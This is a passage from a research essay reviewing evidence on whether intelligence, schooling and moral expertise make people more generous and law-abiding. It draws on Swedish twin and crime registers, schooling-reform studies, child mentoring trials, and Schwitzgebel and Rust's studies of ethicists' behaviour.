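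Ability may not explain all of the remaining link between test scores and generosity. Elinder and Erixson counted men as twins if they had the same parents and were born in the same quarter of the same year. This method can't separate identical twins from fraternal ones, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. Genes that affect both test scores and generosity could therefore explain part of the link, as could events that happened to only one brother. A boy who misses a year of school through illness might score lower than his twin at 18 and also have less money and energy to spare at 50.

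The economists could check one such difference, because psychologists had also rated each man's emotional stability, sociability, persistence and readiness to take responsibility at enlistment. After accounting for test scores, the economists found that the twin with the better rating was no more likely to do any of the three acts. But these were ratings of fitness for military service, and the registers contain no measure of empathy. If the more able twin also tended to be more empathetic, the economists would have attributed the effect of his empathy to his intelligence.

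### What a gift or a vote reveals about values

The twin results are some of the best evidence for the refined reading, which holds that growing competence makes people care more about others. But whether they support it depends on why the more able twin gives and votes more.

Income is the obvious alternative explanation, since able men tend to earn more and richer men can more easily afford to give. The economists therefore compared twins while holding income, years of schooling, marriage and parenthood constant. If ability led to giving only by making men richer, the link should have disappeared once income was held constant. In the working paper, it hardly changed. In the published version, education explained part of it but income did not, which Erixson called surprising in Uppsala University's statement. This comparison can't show that schooling itself made anyone more generous, because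 twins who stayed in school longer may already have differed from their brothers. Changes to the school-leaving age provide a better test.

Elinder and Erixson interpret the remaining association as a sign that intelligence directly affects prosocial behaviour. But intelligence could have this effect by making men more competent. To appear in the register as a donor, a man had to know of a charity, believe that it would use his money well, get round to paying and give the charity his personal number. Each step is easier for someone who reads more and is better organised, even if he cares no more than his brother about the people the charity helps.

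The tax records also contained just 47 percent of the gifts that the approved charities received. The rest came from bequests, organisations, and small or anonymous gifts, so a man who only dropped coins into collecting tins would count as giving nothing. Elinder and Erixson concede that less intelligent people may help in other ways, such as volunteering. They respond more convincingly to the suspicion that able men gave only to get the tax reduction. The reduction applied only to people who gave at least 2,000 kronor a year, and donations did not cluster at that amount.

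The simple model shows a similar problem with voting. The chance that one vote decides an election is tiny, but the outcome affects millions of people. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10 million and the better outcome is worth 100 kronor to each of 9 million Swedes. The expected benefit to everyone else is 900 million ÷ 10 million, or 90 kronor. A man with an *a* of 0.3 values this at 27 kronor, and will vote if he values the time and trouble of going to the polling station at less than that.

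This assumes he knows which outcome is better. If he is only 60 percent sure, his vote has a 40 percent chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, so its expected value to him drops to (0.6 − 0.4) × 27, or about 5 kronor. If the trip costs 20 kronor, he votes when he is certain and stays at home when he is only 60 percent sure, though his *a* is 0.3 in both cases. Elections to the European Parliament are remote from most people's lives, and a man who follows politics easily will be surer of his choice. Voters may also turn out to protect their own interests or to avoid their friends' disapproval. Illness keeps some people at home, and able men tend to be healthier.

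Owning an eco-friendly car is the weakest evidence of the three. Such a car usually costs more than a similar conventional one, so buying it can be a sacrifice for cleaner air. But some buyers may enjoy their neighbours' admiration or like new technology. The car may also have belonged to the man's wife.

Erixson suggests that economic incentives may change more people's behaviour than moral arguments do, because the people moral arguments can persuade have already acted. The registers don't record who heard which argument, so this is a guess about why able men behaved as they did.

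### Asking people how altruistic they are

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking about concern for others directly. Elinder and Erixson had answers from 581 of the enlisted men to questions about how altruistic they were, on a scale from 0 to 10. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on the test rated themselves, on average, 0.15 of a standard deviation more altruistic. This relationship is small, since test scores account for only about 2 percent of the variation in the men's answers (0.15 squared). Under their agreement with the respondents, the economists could not link the answers to the giving records, so they couldn't check whether the men who called themselves altruistic were the ones who gave.

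Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries. They asked people to rate their own skill at mathematics rather than giving them an intelligence test. People who rated themselves one standard deviation higher reported being 0.04 standard deviations more altruistic, a difference too small to notice in everyday life. The relationships between ability and preferences also seemed to vary between countries.

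The worldwide figure may be so low because self-rated skill is a poor substitute for a test. In the Swedish survey, men's ratings of their own mathematics correlated only 0.40 with their test scores. But self-rating could also inflate the link, because people who describe themselves favourably whatever the question will report being both good at mathematics and generous. The Swedish result is more convincing because the army tested the men's ability decades before they answered the survey. Even so, able men may still know better which answer sounds good.

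Other evidence also suggests that the relationship depends on circumstances. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026), based on 24,140 people in the United Kingdom, disputes that cognitive ability predicts prosocial traits uniformly, and examines the role of childhood disadvantage in adults' trust in others.

### Genetic differences between siblings

*Learning to give* (2026) uses *polygenic scores* as another way to try to separate ability from upbringing. These scores add up many small genetic differences, each weighted by how strongly it predicts an outcome such as years of schooling. Siblings have the same parents, but chance determines which of their parents' genes each one inherits. If the sibling with the higher score gives more blood, the giving can't have caused the higher score, because it doesn't change a person's genes.

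In the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, a long-running American survey, people with higher genetic scores for education were more likely to donate blood, give to charity and volunteer. The scores explained about 2 percent of the variation in this behaviour. The association shrank substantially when the researchers accounted for how much education people had completed, so much of it seems to depend on staying in education or its consequences. About a quarter of the association reflected the environment that siblings share.

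There was no clear association with informal helping, such as doing things for friends and neighbours. This counts against the refined reading, because if the qualities that keep people in education also made them care more about others, people with those qualities should help their neighbours more as well as giving more to organisations. Giving to blood services and charities requires people to find out about them, make appointments and fill in forms. Well-educated people may find this easier, and may also know more of the volunteers who ask for donations. But the absence of a clear link is not strong evidence, because less educated people may have more neighbours who need help, and people probably remember a favour less reliably than a blood donation.

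### What happens when ability declines

All these comparisons are between different people. Old age offers a rare chance to observe a change in one person's competence, usually a decline. Russell James (2011), whose study Elinder and Erixson discuss, followed elderly Americans over several years and compared each person with themselves at other times. When their cognitive ability declined, they became less likely to give to charity. Genes and childhood can't explain the change, because they stay the same for each person.

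Pamala Wiepking and James later studied why giving falls among the oldest Americans. In *Why are the oldest old less generous?* (2013), they concluded that it falls mainly because the oldest attend church less often and so get fewer requests for money there, and that declining health and cognition have only modest effects.

They measured cognition with a memory test. An interviewer read out ten nouns and about five minutes later asked how many the person remembered. People who on average remembered one word more than others had 16 percent higher odds of giving over $500 a year. When a person remembered one word fewer than their own average, their odds fell by only 4 percent. As with the Swedish twins, the effect is smaller when the comparison controls for more of people's background. But a single memory test is noisy, and noise also shrinks estimates based on small changes within a person.

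Even the 4 percent may have little to do with concern for others. Someone whose memory is failing may hand their finances to a daughter who makes no donations for them, and the survey had no good measure of this. Some kinds of helping could also affect cognition, rather than the reverse. Gupta (2018) used the same American survey and estimated that volunteering significantly slowed cognitive decline in people aged 60 and over.

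It is also unclear which abilities matter. *Cognitive skills in the charitable giving decisions of the elderly* (2011) compared the charitable giving of 331 mentally healthy people, whose average age was 76, with their scores on 18 narrow tests. Only the tests of spatial memory and drawing predicted who gave. In Sweden, the logical and verbal tests were the strongest predictors. With 18 tests, about one would look significant by chance even if none mattered, so the American result may be partly luck. But if better moral reasoning made people generous, it would be surprising for drawing ability to predict who gave.

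### Violent crime

Crime records cover serious harm to others, and they are strongly linked with test scores. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, matched the enlistment test scores of 700,514 Swedish men born between 1961 and 1975 with convictions up to 2009. They counted offences such as assault, robbery, threats, arson and homicide, but not sexual offences. On the nine-point scale, men with a violent conviction averaged 3.8 and men without one averaged 5.2.

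In the researchers' model of convictions, the coefficient on the score was −0.19 per point. The model is a *probit*, which converts a score into a probability along an S-shaped curve, so the coefficient isn't a percentage. About 6.6 percent of the full brothers in the study had a conviction. In a group with that rate, the coefficient implies a risk of roughly 11 percent for a man scoring one standard deviation below average and between 2 and 3 percent for a man scoring one standard deviation above.

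Adjusting for family income, a single mother and the size of the town where the boy grew up hardly changed the coefficient, which went from −0.19 to −0.18. Comparing brothers changed it much more:

| Who was compared | Coefficient per point |
|---|---|
| Unrelated men (full-brother sample) | −0.19 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.13 |
| Full brothers | −0.10 |

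A list of facts about a child's household evidently misses much of what matters about the home. Parents with the same income may differ greatly in how they discipline their children, including whether they hit them.

Measurement error explains some of the drop. If a man had a bad day at enlistment, his score would be too low, and such errors make up a larger share of the difference between two brothers than of the difference between two strangers. Frisell and colleagues calculated that measurement error alone would reduce the coefficient for full brothers to between −0.14 and −0.17 if the test had normal reliability. The actual figure was −0.10, so family background must account for part of the original link. But more than half of the link remained when brothers were compared. With a coefficient of −0.10, a man one standard deviation below average would have about an 8 percent risk, and a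 man one standard deviation above average would have a 3 to 4 percent risk.

A link that remains when brothers are compared doesn't prove that low ability leads to violence. The comparison fully removes only the influences that brothers share completely. Cognitive ability has a correlation of about 0.5 between full brothers, and the comparison doesn't reduce confounding from other traits that they share to a similar degree. Impulsiveness is probably one such trait, and an impulsive boy may rush through the test and also hit someone in a bar. Some men also had convictions before they took the test, and boys who get into trouble may score lower because they have skipped school.

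If ability does reduce violence, competence could explain the effect in several ways. An assault seldom brings the attacker much, and he risks prison. Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, suggests that intelligent people have more self-control, think further ahead and have better opportunities, so crime tempts them less. The first two are forms of competence and the third is closer to power. None requires more concern for the victim. A selfish man who can foresee five years in prison will avoid attacking anyone, much as the able players at Warwick cooperated when it was profitable.

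Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies in which higher intelligence may go with more violence among people with psychopathic personalities. This fits the explanation well, because such people care very little about others, so their *a* is close to zero and competence would only make them better at getting what they want. The evidence is limited, though, and these people are too rare to affect the general pattern much.

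### Fraud, tax evasion and insider trading

The selfish man has more reason to break the law when a crime pays well and is hard to detect. A person who can falsify accounts, for example, may gain millions with little risk of prison. If the intact reading is right, the link between ability and lawfulness should weaken for such offences and might even reverse, whereas it should hold if the refined reading is right.

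How intelligence relates to white-collar crime is an open question. The Swedish study covered only violence. Stewart-Williams summarises research by Joseph Schwartz and colleagues (2015) on more than 20,000 Finnish men, nearly all of those born in 1987. Offending fell as test scores rose in every category of crime examined, though it levelled off or rose slightly among men with the highest scores. But the records covered ages 15 to 21, when hardly anyone is in a position to commit insider trading or hide income from an international business.

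Executives' crimes would be a poor way to fill the gap, because higher pay among top earners is not a reliable sign of greater ability. Research on Swedish men's wages and test scores found that average ability levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean for those earning more than about €60,000 a year, and that the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them (Linköping University, 2023). An executive who commits fraud may be no more able than his deputy and differ only in having access to the accounts. A fair test would compare people of different ability who have the same access.

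Undetected crime is also a problem, even for the figures on violence. Frisell and colleagues think less able offenders are probably easier to identify and do worse under interrogation and in court. Stewart-Williams cites evidence that more intelligent offenders are better at avoiding arrest, but believes this explains only part of the pattern. Uneven detection and conviction could explain the whole difference between brothers only if violent men one standard deviation above average in intelligence were less than half as likely to be convicted as violent men one standard deviation below. So large a gap seems unlikely for assaults, because there is usually a victim who can describe the attacker.

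It is much easier to believe that unequal detection distorts conviction records for fraud. Suppose that 15 percent of the most able accountants cheat their clients and 10 percent of the least able do. If the authorities catch one in five of the first group's cheats and half of the second's, the conviction rates will be 3 percent and 5 percent, and the most able accountants will look more honest even though more of them cheat.

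Random tax audits would reduce the problem, because the authorities would examine able and less able taxpayers equally often, and researchers could compare the results with enlistment scores. But an auditor can miss a well-hidden account, so the people who are best at hiding money could still look more honest than they are. The Israeli die-roll experiment avoided this difficulty, but the prize was only a few half-hours of leave.

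## Schooling reforms and school programmes: does education change conduct?

Many surveys find that people with more schooling volunteer more but, as with the Swedish twins, those who stayed in school longer may already have differed from the rest. Volunteering can also lead to more schooling. Akar, Akyol and Okten (2019) point out in *Education and Prosocial Behavior* that voluntary work can help a teenager get into university.

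A change in the school-leaving age avoids both problems, because it keeps some teenagers in class for reasons unrelated to their character. Machin and Sandi (2024), in *Crime and Education*, give the example of two American states that let pupils leave at 16, only one of which then raises the age to 17. If people young enough to fall under the new law later commit fewer crimes, and nothing similar happens in the other state, the extra schooling is the likely cause.

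To find the effect of one year of school, economists divide a schooling law's effect on conduct by its effect on years of schooling. Suppose the law adds a quarter of a year to the average person's schooling and lowers the share of people with a conviction by half a percentage point. Each extra year then lowers that share by 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 percentage points.

Leaving-age laws raise average schooling only slightly because most pupils would have stayed on anyway. Dividing the change in conduct by the change in schooling attributes the whole effect to pupils who would otherwise have left, so the estimate applies only to them. Lochner and Moretti (2002), in *The Effect of Education on Crime*, found that American leaving-age laws made more people finish high school but had no effect on how many finished college. We can therefore learn from such studies how more schooling affects 16-year-olds who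 wanted to leave, but almost nothing about the effect of a university degree.

### Turkey: more schooling and less helping

In 1997, a new Turkish law raised compulsory schooling from five years to eight. The military had forced the change during a conflict with the country's Islamist movement, so parents did not expect it. Akar and colleagues compared people born from 1987 to 1993, whom the law covered, with people born from 1979 to 1985, whom it did not. In a national survey in 2014 and 2015, people in both groups had reported how much time they spent over the previous four weeks on 32 kinds of volunteering and helping, most of it informal help to people outside their own household.

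The law raised the share of people who completed eight years of school by 12.8 percentage points among men and 11.6 among women. In an ordinary comparison, men with more schooling did more volunteering and helping. The relationship reversed in an analysis that used only the extra schooling caused by the law. Completing the eight years reduced the time a man spent helping by an estimated 779 minutes over the four weeks. There was no significant effect among women.

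The estimated drop of 779 minutes in time spent helping is too large to believe. Nobody can help for less than zero minutes, so the men whom the law kept in school would otherwise have had to average at least 779 minutes, more than six times the older men's average of 118. The direction of the effect is more credible, since it survived several checks, including a placebo test. Even so, the men under the law were about eight years younger than the others and much more likely to be single, which makes it hard to separate the law's effect from that of age.

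Akar and colleagues think the main reason is work. Men with more schooling earned more and worked longer hours, so they gave up more pay when they spent an afternoon helping a neighbour. In the simple model, if an hour of help is worth 10 to the neighbour and the man's *a* is 0.3, he values it at 3. He helps if the hour would otherwise bring him 2, but if schooling raises that to 4, he goes to work, though he cares about the neighbour as much as before. He may send money instead, which a survey of how people spend their time would not record.

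The economists also found that the extra schooling increased men's leisure and sport by 370 minutes. This counts against an explanation based on lack of time, because men who were too busy to help their neighbours should also have had less time for leisure. The economists suggest that school may have made men more individualistic, which would support the eroded reading. But girls attended the same schools under the same law, and women showed no clear change. Only about a third of Turkish women were in the labour force, so the results for women fit the work explanation better than the individualism one. Higher pay may also explain some of the men's extra leisure, since many pastimes cost money.

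A German reform shows that time pressure alone can change how students behave. Some states cut secondary school by a year but kept the curriculum and total teaching hours, so pupils had 12.5 percent more lessons each week. Akar and colleagues report Christian Krekel's finding (2017) that the share of students who volunteered at least monthly fell by about 19 percent. The fall is hard to attribute to what the schools taught, since the curriculum had not changed.

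They also describe two tests of whether education increases volunteering that do not rely on a school-leaving-age law. John Gibson (2001) compared twins and found that the better educated twin was less likely to volunteer. Thomas Dee (2004) used the fact that teenagers who grow up near a college are more likely to attend one. He found a small negative effect on volunteering that could easily have been due to chance. None of these results supports the idea that schooling increases volunteering.

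### A taste for equality

Volunteering is a poor measure of values if it depends so heavily on free time. In *Education and social preferences*, Yang (2022) instead used survey questions about what people cared about. Yang compared people who had just missed compulsory schooling reforms in 15 European countries with people who were just covered by them. More education increased women's preference for equality but had no significant effect on their altruism. The reforms changed men's schooling too little for Yang to draw conclusions about men.

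The Turkish study found an effect only in men, and the European one could detect effects only in women. These findings do not contradict each other, but together they show little. A preference for equality is a value, but people can hold it without giving anything up. A woman who becomes convinced that the state should narrow the gap between rich and poor has changed her opinion, but she may not be willing to pay more herself. The questions on altruism come closer to measuring that willingness, and the answers to them barely changed.

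### Crime

The results for crime are far more favourable to education. Lochner and Moretti combined changes in American school-leaving-age laws with the 1960, 1970 and 1980 censuses, which recorded whether a man was in prison. Swedish local authorities lengthened compulsory school from seven years to nine at different times during the 1950s and 1960s. Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist (2015), in *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration*, linked that reform to more than 30 years of criminal records. Bell, Costa and Machin (2018), in *Why Does Education Reduce Crime?*, studied 30 later American laws and a 2006 reform in Queensland, Australia, that required 16- and 17-year-olds to be in education, training or work.

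| Setting | Change measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States, men in the 1960–1980 censuses | One more year of school | Chance of being in prison down 0.10 percentage points for white men and 0.37 for black men |
| Sweden, men | One more year of school | Likelihood of conviction down 6.7%, of imprisonment down 15.5% |
| United States, men aged 15–24, later laws | The law itself | Arrests down about 6% |
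| Queensland, pupils followed to age 23 | The law itself | Offending down about 11% |

The American prison figures look tiny because few men are in prison on any given day. Arrests give a better idea of the scale. Machin and Sandi estimate that arrests fall by 11 percent or more for each extra year of average schooling. The reverse happened in Texas, where arrests of young men rose by about 9 percent after the state lowered its school leaving age from 17 to 16 in 1985.

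Lochner and Moretti looked at a survey that asked young people which crimes they had committed. Those with more schooling reported less violence and less property crime, so better lawyers and lenient police do not seem to explain why educated men appear more law-abiding.

The evidence is weaker for women. Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist (2011) reported in a first version of the Swedish study, *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration*, that a year of school made women 11 percent less likely to be convicted. When they enlarged the sample from 25 to 70 percent of the population register, they no longer found a significant effect for women. The effect for men remained, and it may extend to the next generation. Meghir, Palme and Schnabel, in *The Effect of Education Policy on Crime*, found fewer convictions among the sons of men who had gone through the new schools,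 partly because the fathers had committed fewer crimes.

### Wages, patience and attitudes

All this shows that education can change conduct. Whether it does so by changing values is a separate question, and economists' theory on the subject hardly mentions values. In the model that Lochner and Moretti use, a man divides his time between work and crime. He commits crime until the extra money from another hour of it, compared with an hour's work, only just makes up for the risk of punishment. Schooling can shift him towards work in three ways. It raises his wage, so he loses more pay for each hour he spends on crime or in prison. It may change what he gets out of crime. And it may make him more patient, so that he gives more weight to a punishment next year when he compares it with money today.

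Concern for the victim could enter this calculation only as part of what the economists call the "psychic" rewards of crime, meaning how the criminal feels about it. A thief who becomes more patient takes better care of his own future. Hjalmarsson and colleagues add that school may also strengthen people's ties to law-abiding society and surround them with better educated friends, which comes closer to a change in values. But criminal records can't show whether a man stayed out of trouble because he respected other people's property or because he had a job to lose.

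If schooling made people care more about their victims, it should reduce white-collar crimes such as fraud as well as burglary. Hjalmarsson and colleagues report an earlier analysis by Lance Lochner in which arrests for white-collar crime rose with schooling, though not significantly. Cano-Urbina and Lochner (2017), in *The Effect of Education and School Quality on Female Crime*, found that schooling lowered American women's arrest rates for violent and property crime but not for white-collar crime.

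This is what the intact reading predicts, and it fills some of the gap that research on intelligence and crime left. It isn't decisive, because better education may make people more honest and also put more of them in positions where they can embezzle, and the two effects could cancel out.

### Keeping teenagers off the street

Schooling may also reduce crime simply by keeping young people in classrooms, where they have less opportunity to commit it. Economists call this *incapacitation*, the term they also use for the effect of prison. Machin and Sandi describe research by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2003), who compared days when American schools were open with days when they closed for teacher training. When schools were open, juveniles committed less property crime but more violence, presumably because school brings together teenagers who don't get on. These differences appeared from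 one day to the next, too quickly for a change in values to explain them.

Incapacitation should end when pupils leave school, so Bell and colleagues looked at arrests year by year from age 15 to 24. Arrests fell most at the ages when the laws kept people in school, but they were still 3 to 4 percent lower among men aged 19 to 24. Better qualifications and jobs seem unlikely to explain the lower arrests at these ages, because the later American laws had essentially no effect on wages and cut the proportion of people who dropped out of high school by only about half a percentage point. By then few pupils were dropping out, and those who still did were probably the hardest to keep in school.

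The published version, *Why does education reduce crime?* (Bell, Costa and Machin, 2022), attributes most of the longer-run effect of the later laws to *dynamic incapacitation*. A boy who spends his sixteenth year in class may leave school without a criminal record and without having learned to sell drugs or made friends through selling them. It is then easier for him to get an honest job and harder to begin a criminal career.

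The Queensland records follow the same pupils over time. The schooling reform there made people 18 percent less likely to be accused of any offence by age 23. The chance of being accused between 18 and 23 fell by 24 percent among people with no accusation during their school years, but by only 6.6 percent among those who had already been accused at school age.

Comparing those two groups is slightly biased, because the reform affected which pupils ended up in each. Some pupils with clean records would have had an accusation against them under the old law. They were probably more inclined to crime than the rest, so including them should have raised the group's later offending. It fell by a quarter anyway, so the comparison probably understates the reform's effect.

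This result gives little evidence that schooling changes values. The law took away an option during the years when people are most tempted to use it, and so removed some of the disadvantages that make crime attractive later. That is closer to a loss of power than to a gain in competence or a rise in *a*. Several years of staying out of trouble may have made some of these men more considerate through habit, but arrest records don't measure this.

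Some of the bad behaviour may also have moved into schools. Machin and Sandi cite survey evidence that, where states raised their leaving age, more young women missed school because they feared for their safety. Victims are less likely to report a crime that happens at school. Machin and Sandi know of no study of how these laws affected pupils who would have stayed on anyway and now had to share a classroom for another year with pupils who did not want to be there.

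### Better behaviour without higher test scores

A law that changes the school-leaving age affects teenagers' knowledge, prospects, free time and the company they keep, all at once. Some programmes for younger children come closer to separating what children learn to do from how they learn to treat people.

The best-known programme is the Perry Preschool, which ran in Ypsilanti, Michigan, in the 1960s. Researchers randomly chose which of a group of poor African American children would attend. From the age of three or four, the chosen children had morning classes, and a teacher visited them at home in the afternoons. According to *Reducing Racial Inequities in Health*, the children had no higher IQs than the control group at age 10, but at 40 they had higher incomes and had committed fewer crimes.

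Heckman, Pinto and Savelyev (2013), in *Understanding the Mechanisms Through Which an Influential Early Childhood Program Boosted Adult Outcomes*, tried to find out how the programme had produced its effects. The Heckman Equation's *Character skills are more important than IQ in driving better life outcomes* (2025) explains that they sorted 46 measures of the children into IQ, academic motivation and *externalizing behaviour*, which covers lying, cheating, aggression and disrupting lessons. Changes in personality and behaviour explained a sizable part of the programme's effects on adult life.

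The analysis shows that the intelligence test did not measure whatever changed in the Perry children, but not whether they became kinder. A boy who stops hitting his classmates may have begun to care about them, or he may have learned to control his temper, and self-control is part of competence as defined here. The trial had only 123 children, so estimates of how much each factor contributed are uncertain.

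Larger studies have found similar results. Machin and Sandi report that preschool in Boston reduced school discipline problems and juvenile incarceration but had no detectable effect on scores in the state's achievement tests. They also cite work by Diether Beuermann and others (2023) showing that a school's effect on pupils' results in important exams only weakly predicts its effect on their arrests. If learning more made pupils behave better, the schools that improved exam results most should also have reduced arrests most.

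A lottery for school vouchers produced a similar split. Bettinger and Slonim, in *Using Experimental Economics to Measure the Effects of a Natural Educational Experiment*, studied children from low-income families who had all applied for the vouchers. In later experiments, the winners were more generous to charities than the losers, but no more generous to other children. The vouchers had no significant effect on test scores, so they changed conduct, apparently without changing measured ability. But if the winners had come to care more about others, it is odd that they were no more generous to their own classmates. They may just have learned at their new schools that giving to charity is good.

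### Changing what children care about

The most direct evidence of a change in values comes from *Balu und Du*, a German programme that pairs children with volunteers, mostly university students, for an afternoon a week. They may go to the zoo, cook, skate or just talk, but the volunteers do not teach mathematics or moral philosophy.

Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2016), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, recruited 590 families in Bonn and Cologne with low incomes, little education or a single parent. They randomly assigned mentors to 212 of the children, mostly aged seven or eight. Afterwards they measured prosociality in three ways. The children divided stars, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and an unknown child, and charities delivered the toys they gave away. The children also answered questions about how much they trusted people, and their mothers rated how considerate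 and helpful they were.

Children selected for a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the combined measure than those not selected. Only 74 percent of the selected children got a mentor, so if the offer alone had no effect, having a mentor raised scores by about 0.27 ÷ 0.74 = 0.37 standard deviations. Two years after the programme, the selected children still scored 0.22 standard deviations higher. Without mentoring, children from better-off homes scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than children from poorer ones, and the programme closed that gap.

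Trust is a belief about other people, so a child can become more trusting without becoming kinder. But the children also gave away significantly more stars, which is harder to explain without a higher *a*. Flattering reports from grateful mothers can't explain the result, because the mothers' ratings were the only measure that didn't improve significantly. Some children may have shared to please the adult running the game. If so, they still wanted to please adults two years later, when different interviewers came to their homes.

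The children who gained most had mothers who were less prosocial or spent less time talking and playing with them. Kosse and colleagues conclude that the mentors supplied an example and a kind of attention that those children had lacked. Hume's argument about reasoning is compatible with this kind of influence. The finding also makes it plausible that some homes do more to foster both ability and good conduct, which would explain why the link between the two is weaker in comparisons between brothers.

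Other programmes changed values in ways that are neither better nor worse. In *The Effect of Early Childhood Education on Social Preferences*, Cappelen, List and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned American three- and four-year-olds to a full-time preschool, a programme that trained their parents, or neither, and had the children make choices about sharing a few years later. They found that preschool had made children more egalitarian, while the parenting programme had made them put more weight on efficiency relative to fairness. For example, suppose a child can give two other children 4 sweets each, or give one 10 and the other 2. An egalitarian prefers the equal split, while someone who cares about efficiency may prefer the unequal one because it gives out 12 sweets rather than 8. Thoughtful adults often disagree about such cases, and the two groups of children might care about others equally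 but differ over what is good for them.

Schools can also make pupils less kind. In *The Persistent Effect of Competition on Prosociality*, Kosse, Rajan and Tincani report a large randomized trial in which some students competed with one another for two years. At the end, they were less prosocial than the control group. The difference persisted four years later and extended beyond the original setting, which suggests that the students' characters had changed and they weren't just responding to an ongoing contest.

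These trials are evidence against both the refined and the eroded readings as general rules about competence. A weekly trip to the zoo made children more generous and two years of rivalry made students less so, and neither effect required a change in intelligence. Education can change values, but the direction seems to depend on how people treat one another where they learn, which may be quite different in two schools that teach the same syllabus equally well.

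### Do economics courses make students selfish?

Economics is the subject people most often suspect of teaching students to be selfish. Its standard models assume that everyone pursues their own advantage, and students might conclude that they should do the same. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found that American economics majors defected in a prisoner's dilemma about 60 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for other students.

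That gap between economics students and others is large, but it may exist because selfish people are more likely to choose economics. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier tested this at the University of Zurich, where students decide each semester whether to contribute to two funds for fellow students in need. In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (2003), they concluded that economics students gave less because of who enrolled, and that the teaching did not make them more selfish.

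In *Selection or Indoctrination* (2011), Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose tracked student donations at the University of Washington. They found that economics majors gave less than other students, but that studying economics didn't reduce their giving further. Students who took economics courses without majoring in the subject did give less afterwards. However, the donations went to a left-leaning campaign group and a lobby for cheaper tuition. A student who has learned about the side effects of subsidies may doubt that cheaper tuition would help the people it is meant to help, and stop giving without having become more selfish.

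Games with money avoid that difficulty. *Does Economics Make You Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2021) measured the same students' generosity and their beliefs about other people before and after four different intermediate microeconomics courses, and compared the changes with those among students who weren't taking one. It found no discernible effect on self-interest, or on how selfish the students thought other people were, whatever the course contained. Students normally take an introductory course first, so any effect of first exposure would already have happened. But if studying economics steadily reduced people's concern for others, another semester should have had some effect.

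## Professional ethicists compared with other professors

A semester of economics may be too short to change how anyone behaves, but professors of ethics have spent decades thinking about right and wrong. If moral reasoning improves conduct, it should have improved theirs. They are also a cleaner test than graduates in general, because expertise in ethics brings no obvious power. An ethicist has much the same education, job and authority over students as a logician or a historian, and a university would punish all three for the same offences.

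Two American philosophers, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, have led most of the research. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) sets out two assumptions on which the research depends. The first is that ethicists reflect on practical moral questions more often than their colleagues do, and the second is that the two groups are otherwise similar. Neither assumption is certain. For example, someone who studies the logic of moral language may never ask whether she ought to give more to charity.

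If both assumptions hold, ethicists should behave better than their colleagues on the refined reading and worse on the eroded reading. On the intact reading, they should behave about the same, except perhaps where their work has taught them something about who gets hurt.

### Library books, emails and conference fees

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, bring together the results of all their studies up to that time. These are the main ones:

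| Conduct | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed library books missing or over a year overdue | 8.5% (ethics books) | 5.7% (other philosophy books) | – |
| Votes per year in public elections | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Student emails answered | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Conference fees unpaid | 26% | 24% | – |
| Audible remarks during talks, per 100 audience-hours | 1.0 | 0.9 | – |
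| Left a cup behind after a talk | 17% | 18% | – |
| Left other rubbish behind | 12% | 12% | – |
| Registered organ donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or early 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Reported giving at least 3% of income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Gave at least one suspicious survey answer | 56% | 56% | – |

The data on conference fees come closest to testing what people do when nobody will punish them. The American Philosophical Association charged speakers a modest fee to attend its meetings but could not enforce it. It gave the researchers encrypted lists of who had paid between 2006 and 2008. About a quarter of those on the programme had not paid, and speakers in ethics sessions were no more likely to pay than anyone else.

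For the email study, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors more than 3,000 emails from invented undergraduates, asking, for example, about office hours or an upcoming course. Ethicists replied slightly more often than other professors, but even in a sample that large, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Missing library books are the one measure on which ethicists clearly did worse. Among fairly obscure books, which specialists are the most likely to borrow, ethics books were about 1.5 times as likely to be missing as non-ethics books. But a library catalogue does not show whether a professor or a graduate student kept a book, and with so many measures, one difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

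The results on charity are the most confusing. Philosophers outside ethics reported giving the least. But the researchers had promised half of the people they surveyed a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they responded, and only philosophers outside ethics responded noticeably more often with this offer (67 percent, compared with 59 percent without it). The offer made no difference among ethicists.

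Schwitzgebel and Rust then combined 17 measures, counting how often people broke the relevant norm. Ethicists broke it in 20.8 percent of 8,477 observations and other philosophers in 21.1 percent of 9,568. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points lower for ethicists to 0.8 points higher.

That interval looks more precise than it should. Nearly half of the observations of ethicists concern talking, slamming doors and leaving litter at conferences, where the researchers compared the audiences of ethics sessions with those of other sessions. Some people at the ethics sessions will have been specialists in other fields, such as logic, which would blur any real difference. When Schwitzgebel and Rust gave every measure equal weight, the rates were 30.1 and 31.0 percent, so the conclusion does not depend on the conference observations, although an average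 can hide real differences in opposite directions.

Many philosophers don't expect ethicists to behave better than other philosophers. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel 2013) describes a short questionnaire that passers-by at a 2007 conference filled in in exchange for chocolate. Asked to compare the two groups, 35 percent said ethicists behave better, 46 percent said about the same and 19 percent said worse. Other respondents compared one particular ethicist in their own department with one particular specialist in metaphysics and epistemology. They rated the ethicist higher in 44 percent of cases and lower in 30 percent, but this lead came mainly from respondents who worked on ethics themselves.

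### Opinions about meat, and what was for dinner

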